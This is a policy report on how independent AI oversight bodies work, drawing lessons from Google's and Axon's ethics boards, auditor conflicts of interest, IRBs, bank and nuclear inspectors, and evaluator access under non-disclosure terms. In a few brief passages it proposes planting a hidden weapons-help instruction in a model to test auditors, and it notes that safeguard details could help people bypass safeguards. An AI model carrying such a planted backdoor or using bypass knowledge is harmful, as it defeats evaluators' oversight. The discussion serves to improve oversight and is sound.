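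The members included the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the diplomat William Burns, who later ran the CIA. Two others proved controversial. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that worked on drones and defence, and Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, another member, asked Google staff how they had selected the members. She recounts in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) that they had looked for knowledge Google lacked, a wide range of backgrounds, and people who would criticise the company bluntly but could listen to others and change their minds. Google had not asked the members to approve one another, and they learned from an email who their colleagues would be.

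Many Google employees objected to James because of her past comments about transgender people and immigrants. On 1 April they published a petition for her removal. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) reports 2,476 employee signatures. The petitioners accused Google of valuing "proximity to power over the wellbeing of trans people", other LGBTQ people and immigrants. Someone involved in choosing James had defended the decision as "diversity of thought". The petitioners replied, in a passage that Boing Boing (2019) reprinted, that appointing her endorsed her views as worth including in Google's decisions.

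Acquisti had already withdrawn within days of the announcement. KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* describes the council as falling apart in stages. On 4 April Google closed it and wrote at the top of the original announcement that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment". James (2019) gave her side in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, whose full title adds that she was instead "treated with hostility".

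Bryson saw the council as a way to find faults in Google's policies, and she stresses that nobody meant it to control the company or to consist of ethicists. On that view, a member with unpopular opinions could help by seeing problems that the others would miss. The petitioners, by contrast, saw a seat as an honour and a source of influence, so they thought Google should not give one to someone they believed would harm the people most at risk from its products.

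Google had encouraged both readings. It chose people for their readiness to disagree, but it also announced them with some ceremony and connected them with its ethical principles. It could perhaps have consulted the same eight people separately and without publicity. That would have avoided the argument about honour but not the one about influence, and the public would have known less about who was advising the company.

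Before it closed, the council was due to spend a whole day, at least a quarter of its planned time, testing a draft policy on face recognition. Bryson thought everyone would be less safe without that meeting, including the groups on whose behalf people had attacked the council. Others expected less from the council. One expert who spoke to MIT Technology Review said that ethics boards are "nobody's day job" and allow only infrequent, high-level conversations. Another, Anna Lauren Hoffmann of the University of Washington, thought Google should look within the company and empower employees who stand with vulnerable groups.

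Nobody can know whether Google would have followed the council's advice. But the episode shows that Google's staff had more power over this decision than its advisers did, because the company needed the staff every day. That power has limits, and Gebru and Mitchell both lost their jobs at Google within the next two years.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside experts in technology, policing and privacy. The chair was Barry Friedman, who founded the Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school.

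Members of Axon's board understood that they could only advise, but their operating principles, by Friedman's account, required Axon to consult them before announcing a plan such as an armed drone. A member who attended both official meetings in a year earned $15,000, which was more than DeepMind's reviewers received but probably too little for most professors or lawyers to depend on.

In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on its body cameras. Members thought the technology was too unreliable and worked less well for some groups than for others. An officer who trusted a false match could stop, or even shoot, an innocent person. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being but continued to research it.

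Axon's decision to wait on face recognition is the best example from these boards of a company following advice that might have cost it sales. It is hard to say how much the advice mattered, because Axon also had commercial reasons to wait. San Francisco had banned its own police from using face recognition a month earlier. The decision also did not settle the question permanently. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Axon described the trial as early research, not a product launch.

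Members later listed other results in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They said Axon had withdrawn a new tool for collecting data from social media sites and promoted laws to control licence plate readers. Axon had also set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products, they said, after the board insisted that communities, not the police, should be Axon's ultimate customers. Although people who have given years to a board may overestimate their influence, these members were resigning in protest and had little reason to flatter Axon.

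#### The vote on Taser drones

In the spring of 2022, Axon brought the board a proposal for a small trial of Taser-equipped drones. Police would use the drones only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun, so a drone could save a life. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. The members knew Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need. They had just begun to write a public report on the proposal and their discussions.

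On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far larger plan to develop Taser drones and station them in schools and other public places, alongside cameras that streamed live video. If the Taser did not stop an attacker, a drone could ram the person as a distraction, according to Fortune (2022).

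Axon made the announcement even though Friedman and other board members had pleaded with it to wait. "I begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board, Friedman said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Many of the other members thought the company was exploiting the shootings in Uvalde and, ten days before that, Buffalo.

Smith rejected that charge. He believed that the drone could save lives and that the public needed to hear the idea as part of the debate about school safety (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). He thought the only workable response to a mass shooter at that time was another person with a gun.

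The members considered the drones a distraction with no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings. They had also warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, which they expected to harm communities of colour and others the police already watch too closely.

Nine members resigned on 6 June. Published counts of the full board range from 11 to 13, but the 8–4 vote suggests at least 12. Axon paused the project as the news broke. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) quotes the company's statement that the announcement had been meant to start a conversation. This is a weak defence, because Axon could have started that conversation with its board, as it had promised to do.

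The vote alone does not explain why the nine resigned. Eight people had voted against the trial, so unless the membership changed in between, at least one of those who resigned had not. The resigning members also wrote that they had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before. This time they could not accept a much more dangerous plan, which Axon announced in a hurry and without the consultation it had promised.

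#### What followed

The former members still published a report on the drones, calling the announcement a breach of Axon's promise to consult them. Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. It remained interested in drones after the resignations, and in 2023 it bought a company that makes them for military and police use.

A new council can include people whom the old board lacked, such as residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods. But different members would not have prevented the 2022 dispute, because the board gave clear advice and the chief executive heard it. A fixed notice period would be more useful. Axon could promise, for example, not to announce any new weapon until 30 days after the council had received the plan, and to publish the council's opinion with the announcement. Under such a rule, Smith could still have gone ahead, but not within nine days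 of a massacre, and journalists would have had the board's objections when they wrote their first stories.

### Resignation as a sanction

Members of an advisory board cannot fine a company or stop a product, so resigning together is usually the strongest thing they can do. It shows customers and staff that people who have seen the company's plans no longer want to be associated with those plans. This probably hurts Axon more than it would hurt most companies, because many of its customers are city police forces, and a city council that reads about the resignations can ask why the city is buying from Axon.

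The effect of the resignations is hard to separate from that of the public outcry. EFF (2022), a digital rights group that had campaigned against the drones, thanked both the members and everyone who had complained on social media. EFF was also close to the events because Jennifer Lynch, one of the nine, worked there, though she had served on the board in a personal capacity.

Resigning also has drawbacks for board members. When Axon's members left, they lost their "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were planning, which they had valued because it let them warn legislators early. Members can resign only once, and the company can then choose more agreeable successors. A company that already wants to be rid of its board may even welcome the resignations. DeepMind's reviewers never had the chance to resign over the move to Google, because the same reorganisation ended their panel.

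A single resignation puts less pressure on a company than a group resignation. After Acquisti withdrew, Google still had seven of its eight advisers, and it closed the council only after thousands of employees had protested.

The threat to resign may therefore be more useful than resigning, provided that executives believe it. Members could agree when they join that they will all resign if the company breaks a particular promise, such as the promise to consult them, and could publish that agreement. A chief executive would then know, before rushing an announcement, that failing to consult the board would lead all its members to resign. The agreement should cover broken promises but not rejected advice, because a board that resigned whenever it was overruled would not last long.

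### Different failures, different remedies

| Question | DeepMind Health panel | Google's council | Axon's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | A DeepMind co-founder; from 2018, DeepMind had the final say | Google | Axon chose the first members |
| Who can remove? | DeepMind and its owner could close the panel | Google could close the council | Axon could replace the board |
| Who pays? | DeepMind paid for staff and experts, and from 2018 for members | Nobody; the posts were unpaid | Axon, up to $15,000 a year for two meetings |
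| Who decides what they see? | DeepMind, which gave "almost unfettered access" | Google | Axon, which showed members some products before launch |
| Who sets the questions? | The panel | Mostly Google | Axon brought proposals, and members raised wider concerns |
| Who approves publication? | The panel, with five days' notice for extra reports from 2018 | Google planned to publish a summary | The board wrote public reports |
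| What must the company do? | Nothing binding, though DeepMind replied in public | Nothing | Consult the board, by Friedman's account; it could reject the advice |

DeepMind's 2014 board is missing from the table because its terms were never public. The other three were all weak on appointment and removal, but Axon's members still voted against its plans and denounced it in public, and DeepMind's reviewers published a good deal of criticism. Appointment and removal alone therefore don't show whether a board will serve the company. Reputation probably helps explain the dissent, because the Axon and DeepMind groups both included people whose careers elsewhere could suffer if they appeared to defend a company.

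Axon's main failure was inadequate consultation. The board's members were independent enough to say no, and protecting them better from dismissal would not have made Smith wait for their opinion. The board also lacked power, so Smith could have gone ahead even after a full consultation. A notice period would address the consultation problem, but only a binding vote would let the board stop him.

The DeepMind Health panel failed on independence because the panel itself had no protection, not because its members were timid. The company had given them freedom of speech, but it had not protected the panel. A contract with the hospitals or a purpose trust could have done so.

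Google's council failed at member selection. Google tried to choose people who would disagree with one another, but didn't first find out whether its employees would accept them. An outside committee could have published its criteria and invited comments on a list of candidates. Some employees would still have objected to James, but they would have done so before she accepted a seat, and Google could have dealt with their objections without closing the council.

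These distinctions also help in judging newer boards, such as OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The council is advisory and has no more formal power than Axon's board had, but a company that wants to know how a chatbot affects a distressed teenager has good reason to listen to its members. Given what happened at Axon, it is worth asking whether OpenAI must consult the members before it announces a product, and whether they can publish their advice if it fails to consult them.

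### The successes that nobody reports

These cases overrepresent boards that collapsed, because resignations and petitions make news. When a board persuades a company to drop a plan that nobody outside has heard of, journalists usually have nothing to report. The company may not want to reveal that it considered the plan, and confidentiality terms may keep the members silent. Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data was a success that could easily have stayed private. The members mentioned it in a single clause of their statement, while explaining why they had once believed in the board.

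Failures can also go unreported. A board may approve everything it sees, or a company may stop arranging meetings without announcing that the board has ended. DeepMind's first board could have been a great success or done almost nothing. Including the unreported cases might therefore make advisory boards look better or worse, and it would be wrong to assume that most of those boards worked.

Better records would help show whether a board's advice changes what a company does. A company could keep a dated register of every question it put to its board, the advice it received and what it then did, and publish the entries after two years, when most commercial secrets are out of date. The register would also need to record what the company intended before it asked. Suppose the ethics board at Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier, advises against selling a tool that imitates voices,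 and Larkfield drops it. If a memo from the previous week shows that Larkfield had already booked the launch event, the advice probably made the difference. If the memo shows that engineers had already given up on the tool, the board merely agreed with their decision.

Researchers would also need a list of all such boards, including little-known ones, so that they could follow each from its founding. In 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel knew of only one other arrangement like its own, the Guardian Council at the digital identity company Yoti. That council has attracted far less attention than Google's, which lasted nine days. Interviews could fill some of the gaps. Former members tend to exaggerate their influence and companies like to appear responsive, so researchers could question them separately and look for costly decisions that both attribute to the board.

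As with Meta's Oversight Board, a simple count of accepted recommendations would be misleading. DeepMind Health's two annual reports come closest to what is needed, because they show which requests the company met and which it left unanswered. The unanswered requests concerned its relationship with Google. No third report followed to show whether Google ever answered them.

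## Whether pay and familiarity change a reviewer's judgement

Axon paid its ethics board members up to $15,000 a year, and most of them still voted against its drones. This doesn't show that money is harmless, because nobody knows how they would have voted unpaid or for ten times as much. Other fields have had to decide which ties should disqualify a reviewer, and in some of those fields researchers have measured what happens when the ties change.

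### A stock exchange's test

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most companies it lists to have a majority of independent directors. Certain ties automatically disqualify a director from being considered independent. Any other director counts as independent only if the board decides that they have no "material relationship" with the company, either directly or through another organisation.

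Most of the automatic bars cover the previous three years. A director does not count as independent if, in that time, they worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, not counting fees for sitting on the board. The same applies if, in any one of those years, the company paid the director's current employer more than $1 million or 2% of the employer's gross revenue, whichever is greater, for goods or services.

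Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier, wants a professor, Ruth Feld, on its ethics board. Larkfield pays her $60,000 a year as a consultant and has given her laboratory a $200,000 grant. The exchange wrote its test for company directors, but Larkfield could apply it to Feld. She would pass all the automatic parts, and would also pass with some other ties to the company.

| Feld's tie to Larkfield | Automatic result | Reason |
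|---|---|---|
| $60,000 a year for consulting | Pass | Half the limit |
| $200,000 grant to her laboratory | Pass | Far below $1 million; a donation to a university would not count at all |
| A large holding of Larkfield shares | Pass | Shares alone are no bar |
| A job there that ended four years ago | Pass | Outside the three years |
| A job there that ended two years ago | Fail | Inside the three years |
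| A husband who is its finance chief | Fail | The test covers close relatives who are executives |
| Hopes of a job there next year | Pass | The test covers only past and present ties |

The test is weakest when applied to the grant. The 2% limit is based on the whole employer's revenue, so if Feld's university takes in $3 billion a year, Larkfield could buy $60 million of research from it annually without disqualifying her, even if that money kept her laboratory open. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent*. That is stricter for someone who runs a small testing firm and looser for someone at a large university.

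The second part of the test could make up for this. Under the NYSE's commentary, which mentions charitable ties, boards should consider a relationship from the standpoint of both the director and the director's organisation. A careful board might well decide that a grant paying two of Feld's researchers is material, but the decision would be made by directors of the company that gave the grant.

The lenient treatment of shares makes sense for directors but very little sense for an ethics board. The exchange worries about directors who are too close to managers, and a director who owns shares has a reason to stop managers from wasting money. An ethics board, however, may have to recommend a delay that costs every shareholder money.

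### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A rule like this assumes that money changes what reviewers report. The best test of that assumption comes from Gujarat, India, where factories that may pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

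They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants, and randomly chose about half to follow new rules. The others went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than it cost to take all the measurements properly.
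3. Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary, so that they could average across pollutants. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings.

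Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings put 59% of them above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Factories were paying so little that some auditors had probably not measured anything.

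Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the old-style audits than in the repeat checks. Under the new rules, the factory could not choose or pay its auditor, and someone might check the auditor's work. These rules cut the gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the change was not simply due to the experiment attracting more honest auditors.

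Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, although a few extremely dirty plants in that group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished factories. It seldom threatened to close a plant slightly above the limit, but it issued closure notices or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

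Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They combined the changes because auditors could take a higher fee without improving their work if nobody checked it, and because, with checks alone, auditors who wanted factories to rehire them would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Two findings hint at the effects of separate parts. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the accuracy bonus began, and audit firms that had recently had a repeat check became more accurate even at factories under the old rules. But the researchers did not randomise either of these. The Gujarat experiment therefore does not prove that AI companies should pay into a common fund, which was only one of the four changes.

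Some of the package would be hard to copy in AI. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. If a developer knows that only three organisations can test its models, it can cultivate all three. Repeat checks would work for some tasks, such as running the same biological weapons test on the same version of a model, but they would not settle whether a company's safeguards are good enough, since two honest experts could disagree. The factories cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on the audit reports. A developer that faces no penalty for a bad report has less reason to respond to it, even if it is accurate.

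The lesson about who hires the reviewer probably carries over to AI reviewers. If auditors would distort a measurement that an engineer could repeat the following week, there is little reason to expect them to be more careful with a judgement that nobody can check.

### Bias that reviewers don't notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) wrote *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. They argued that most professionals are unaware of the pressures that gradually slant their conclusions, and sincerely resent any suggestion of bias. They called this moral seduction, a subtler problem than deliberate fabrication, which an auditor is aware of committing.

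People with a stake in a conclusion look for facts that support it and examine unwelcome facts more critically. Auditing makes this bias worse, because people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and auditors mostly approve what a client has written.

The auditor's commitment then grows each year. In the first year, the auditor allows a practice at the edge of the rules. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and an auditor who objected would have to explain why they accepted the earlier version. By the third year, the auditor is endorsing a clear breach, hoping the client will fix it, and by the fourth they are both hiding it. At each stage, objecting would certainly and immediately lose the auditor income and goodwill, while staying silent only risks disgrace later. An AI reviewer who accepted a company's excuse for skipping a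 safety test last year would be in the second year of this sequence.

Moore and colleagues argue that losing a large client could end the career of the audit partner in charge, even if the firm would survive. This is their reply to the usual defence that a large audit firm would never risk its name for one client. Andersen had an internal group to uphold its professional standards, but senior people overruled the group's advice on Enron.

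Their account of Andersen's decline is a hypothesis based on laboratory research on judgement. They acknowledge that there is only indirect evidence on whether a client's power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality, and that studies of consulting fees disagree. Later experiments support the part about sincerity. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party shifted people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective, so the participants seem to have believed what they said. But a laboratory task lasts about an hour and puts nobody's reputation at risk, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what happens over a career in auditing.

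If much of the bias is unconscious, threatening reviewers with punishment will reduce it less than removing the tie that causes it. Moore and colleagues also suggest making reviewers answer to experts they respect and whose opinions they cannot predict. An organisation that tests AI models could do this cheaply by having a second team, with no contact with the company, question each draft before the company sees it.

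### Industry ties on medical ethics boards

AI ethics boards resemble the institutional review boards (IRBs) that approve medical research on people in the United States. Members of both usually serve part-time, and both draw on a limited number of specialists, many of whom also work with industry.

In 2006 Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues published a survey of IRB members in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 893 members they wrote to, 574 replied (Los Angeles Times, *Financial ties found among clinical trials*). In the previous year, 36% had had at least one financial tie to a company, such as research funding, consulting work or shares. About 15% said that their board had considered a study sponsored by a company they had a relationship with, or by its competitor (HealthDay, *Industry Ties Common But Many Patients Unconcerned*). Of these members,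 58% always told the board about the tie, and 65% never voted on the study, while about a third voted at least occasionally.

More than 85% of members said that colleagues' ties had never improperly influenced a decision. Moral seduction theory predicts that people will say this whether or not it is true. Campbell told Imaging Technology News that finding an effect would require another method, such as checking whether a relationship had contributed to studies that went wrong.

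Boards were not well placed to know when members with conflicts of interest voted. In a 2009 survey, a third of IRB chairs at leading research institutions said their boards did not require voting members to disclose industry ties, according to ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*. The chairs reported no votes by members with a conflict, although a third of the conflicted members in the earlier survey had admitted to voting (Harvard Gazette's *Policies regarding IRB members’ industry contacts often lacking* (2009)). The two surveys covered different people in different years, but the most likely explanation is that many chairs did not know that members with conflicts were voting.

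Klitzman (2011), in *Members of the Same Club*, interviewed 46 IRB chairs, members and administrators and found that reviewers had personal as well as financial ties. Some members wanted to help the researcher whose project they were judging, while others were rivals. Conflicts that looked non-financial were often indirectly financial, because a colleague or the whole institution stood to gain. Members often decided for themselves whether to step aside. Feld's laboratory grant is this kind of tie, and leaving the decision to her would depend on her noticing a bias she may sincerely believe she doesn't have.

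#### A fictitious study

Some IRBs are businesses that charge a fee for each review, so a researcher can choose the quickest or the most lenient. According to BioWorld, a congressional committee was worried about researchers choosing boards this way and asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, to test the boards undercover.

GAO investigators invented a medical device and the companies behind it, forged the supporting documents and sent the study to three commercial boards (Kutz, *Human Subjects Research*, 2009). Two rejected it outright, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it. The investigators did everything by email or fax without meeting anyone. They also set up a bogus board that could have approved the study. Kutz told Congress that the system was vulnerable to "unethical manipulation". The health department admitted that it did not consider whether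 the boards listed on researchers' applications were adequate, although the law required it to.

The test cannot show that Coast approved the study because of its fee. Three boards are too few to estimate how often commercial review fails, and GAO sent nothing to university boards for comparison. Coast may just have been careless. The test does show that one lax reviewer is enough to get a study approved when the applicant can choose the reviewer. Two boards rejected the study, but a real company could have used the third board's approval. Developers that choose their own evaluators under Europe's code of practice, or their own auditors under the White House Accord, have the same opportunity.

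A regulator could apply this method to AI by giving an auditor a model with a deliberately planted flaw, such as a hidden instruction to help with weapons, and checking whether the auditor reports it. This would measure performance directly, and auditors who did not know which models had planted flaws would have to take every assignment seriously.

### Bank examiners who work inside banks

Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on reviewers who share an office with the people they review. The evidence on banks is mostly testimony. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest US banks, asked the finance professor David Beim to study what had gone wrong. Beim (2014) told a Senate committee about the request.

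Beim's report found that many people thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference". Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* reports that examiners who worked in the banks relied on good relations with bankers and often thought a non-confrontational style helped. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". Beim says in PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) that senior officers at the New York Fed asked him to remove that remark, and he refused.

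The three-week figure is alarming, but it is one person's impression of colleagues, and the report also had other explanations. Some interviewees blamed a lack of seniority and training (CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014)). Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) recounts that examiners were also afraid to contradict their superiors, who used layers of vetting to water down findings. Managers could therefore soften a report even if the bank had not won over the examiner.

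After the financial crisis, the New York Fed hired new specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance. It placed her at Goldman Sachs in November 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio at Goldman and the Fed before the Fed dismissed her in May 2012 (ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*). In one recording, her superior called a Goldman deal with a Spanish bank "legal but shady", yet the examiners pressed the company about it only gently.

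Segarra sued, saying that the Fed had fired her in retaliation for refusing to withdraw a negative finding about Goldman. A judge dismissed the case because the facts did not fit the statute she had used, without ruling on whether she was right (ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra’s Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*). The Fed said in a statement quoted by PBS NewsHour that its decision to fire her was "based entirely on performance grounds".

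By Segarra's own account, working inside Goldman did not make her deferential. She lasted seven months, longer than the three weeks in Beim's footnote, and the pressure she described came from the Fed. So the protections for seconded staff described earlier, which mostly restrain the host company, would not have been enough. An embedded AI reviewer also needs some protection from their own employer if it wants to stay on good terms with the developer, as a testing organisation hoping for early access to the next model easily might.

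### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects closeness to a plant and its staff to affect its resident inspectors, and has rules to limit that closeness. Each operating site has at least two inspectors, who may normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years and may not own shares in the companies that run the plants. They must also keep their social lives separate from those of plant staff, which can be awkward in a small town where the plant is the main employer.

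These rules did not prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Resident inspectors had seen signs of the leak, including acid deposits on the lid and clogged air filters. The GAO concluded in 2004 that the inspectors had not recognised what these signs could mean and had not fully reported them to colleagues who might have. The commission rated the operator a good performer throughout the years when the corrosion was probably growing.

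That rating may reflect familiarity, since people ask fewer questions of a company they think well of. But the GAO gives at least as much weight to the inspectors' lack of knowledge, which rules about friendships or shares would not fix. AI companies change their systems far more often than power stations do, so an embedded reviewer may be even more likely to see a warning sign without recognising it. An ethicist reading an unfamiliar test log would need a specialist to call, as the inspectors did.

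### Whether rotation helps

Rotation is meant to prevent familiarity, but a newcomer also knows less. Moore and colleagues wanted companies to change audit firms on a fixed schedule. They cited three works as showing that audits get worse as the relationship lengthens, although one is a 1961 treatise on the philosophy of auditing rather than an empirical study. Since 2002, American law has required only the lead partner to change, every five years, and the firm can stay.

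Later research on audit firms mostly suggests the opposite, that auditors do worse in their early years with a client. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan (2002) studied 117 companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors in their early years with a client were more likely to have given no warning. Van Johnson, Inder Khurana and Kenneth Reynolds (2002) found that accounts were less reliable when the auditor had been there for two or three years than for four to eight, with no decline after nine years or more. Neither study was an experiment, and companies in trouble may change auditors more often, which would make new auditors look worse than they are.

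Individual reviewers may behave differently from firms. In Australia, Peter Carey and Roger Simnett (2006) found that audit partners who had stayed with a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that it might fail. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) examined nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at suppliers' factories around the world. Inspectors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before and when the factory paid for the inspection. Factories may have improved between visits, which could explain some of the first effect.

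Together, these results favour keeping the same audit firm but changing the partner. The new partner inherits the firm's files and methods but has no friendships or past decisions to protect. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's books.

Rotating auditors is also a weak safeguard on its own. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, but the 29-point gap existed anyway because each new auditor also depended on the factory for payment.

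The auditing figures cannot simply be copied into a contract for Larkfield's embedded ethicist. A financial auditor may spend a few weeks a year with a client, while the ethicist is there every day, so both knowledge and loyalty will grow faster. A two-year term, with a few months' overlap between successive ethicists, is a reasonable guess. The overlap matters more than the exact length, because the newcomer can learn the systems from the predecessor and may question things the predecessor has stopped noticing.

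### Choosing reviewers when most experts have ties

Brundage and colleagues warned that excluding everyone with shares in AI companies would leave too few qualified auditors, and research funding raises the same problem. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Slightly more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies, but this does not show that the funding changed anyone's views.

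The evidence that disclosing a conflict of interest protects against bias is poor. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had volunteers estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the volunteers' estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Valuing a jar of coins is very different from reviewing a safety report, but the result is a good reason not to assume that declaring an interest solves the problem.

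The prospect of a future job may affect a reviewer's judgement as much as present fees. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that some of this leniency extended to other likely employers. The NYSE test's three-year look-back doesn't cover future jobs, so a waiting period like the two years suggested for Brandt seems at least as important.

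The $60,000 Feld receives for consulting should disqualify her for as long as she receives it. It is a recurring payment that Larkfield can stop, much like the fee a factory paid its auditor, and she could give it up before joining. The grant is harder to judge because other people's jobs may depend on it. If Larkfield has already paid the whole sum and cannot take it back, she might serve after disclosing it, provided her laboratory does not apply for more. If Larkfield decides each year whether to renew it, she should not vote on Larkfield's products. She should also sell any shares. Her job at a different AI company five years ago is a much weaker reason to exclude her, although the rest of the board should not all have worked there too.

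Organisations that test AI models have begun to write such policies. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has rules on funding and conflicts of interest. A board can also use experts without giving them a vote, much as accident investigators use manufacturers' engineers. Feld could explain to Larkfield's board how a model works, answer questions and leave before the members decide.

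## How reviewers can see documents and code under non-disclosure terms

A reviewer with no financial ties to an AI company still has to see its documents and systems, and the company will usually ask for a non-disclosure agreement first. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes what a company would want to keep from an outside evaluator. The most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars when the paper was written, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying for the training. The model's design and training methods are trade secrets, because a rival who learned them could build an equally good model with less computing power. Training data may include personal information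 that privacy law stops the company from sharing. Details of the model's safeguards would help people get around them.

Companies also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues mention that hiding training data can protect a company from copyright claims, and that a company could submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. An NDA protects these secrets as well as the legitimate ones unless its wording distinguishes between them.

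Reviewers need to know that the version they tested is the one on sale. They also need a version without safeguards, to find out what the model could do if someone bypassed them. Seeing the training data helps reviewers interpret results. For example, GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a graphics language, but programmers had already posted many animal drawings in that language online, and the model may have learned from them.

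### Six levels of access

An AI company can give reviewers evidence at six levels, from public documents to a copy of the model that the reviewer takes away.

| What the reviewer gets | What it lets them verify | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the company's promises are clear and agree with one another | The company chose what to publish |
| Internal documents | Whether published results match the full test reports | A leak of trade secrets or hazardous details |
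| Interviews with staff | Why the company made a decision, and who objected | Managers may punish candour, and staff may misremember |
| Queries to a model | Whether the model does something dangerous when asked | The reviewer may miss hidden flaws, or misuse a version without safeguards |
| Code or weights on the company's machines | How a safeguard works, and what happens inside the model | The reviewer may work out trade secrets, and the company can watch the reviewer |
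| Copies that the reviewer keeps | The same, but in private and as often as they like | A thief could steal the model from the reviewer |

Some internal documents are much more useful to reviewers than others. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosure into minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels. At the minimal level, a company may only confirm that outside results are consistent with its own. OpenAI once gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, such an assurance. At the substantial level, the company describes its test methods and sample sizes. At the comprehensive level, it hands over full reports and transcripts, which can show whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the testers did not try hard enough. The transcripts may also name particular pathogens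 or ways to get around a safeguard, so a leak could do serious harm.

The framework leaves out interviews, which matter more when a reviewer is examining how a company made a decision. An engineer can explain why a team set a risk threshold at 50% instead of 20%, but the reviewer then needs documents to check the explanation.

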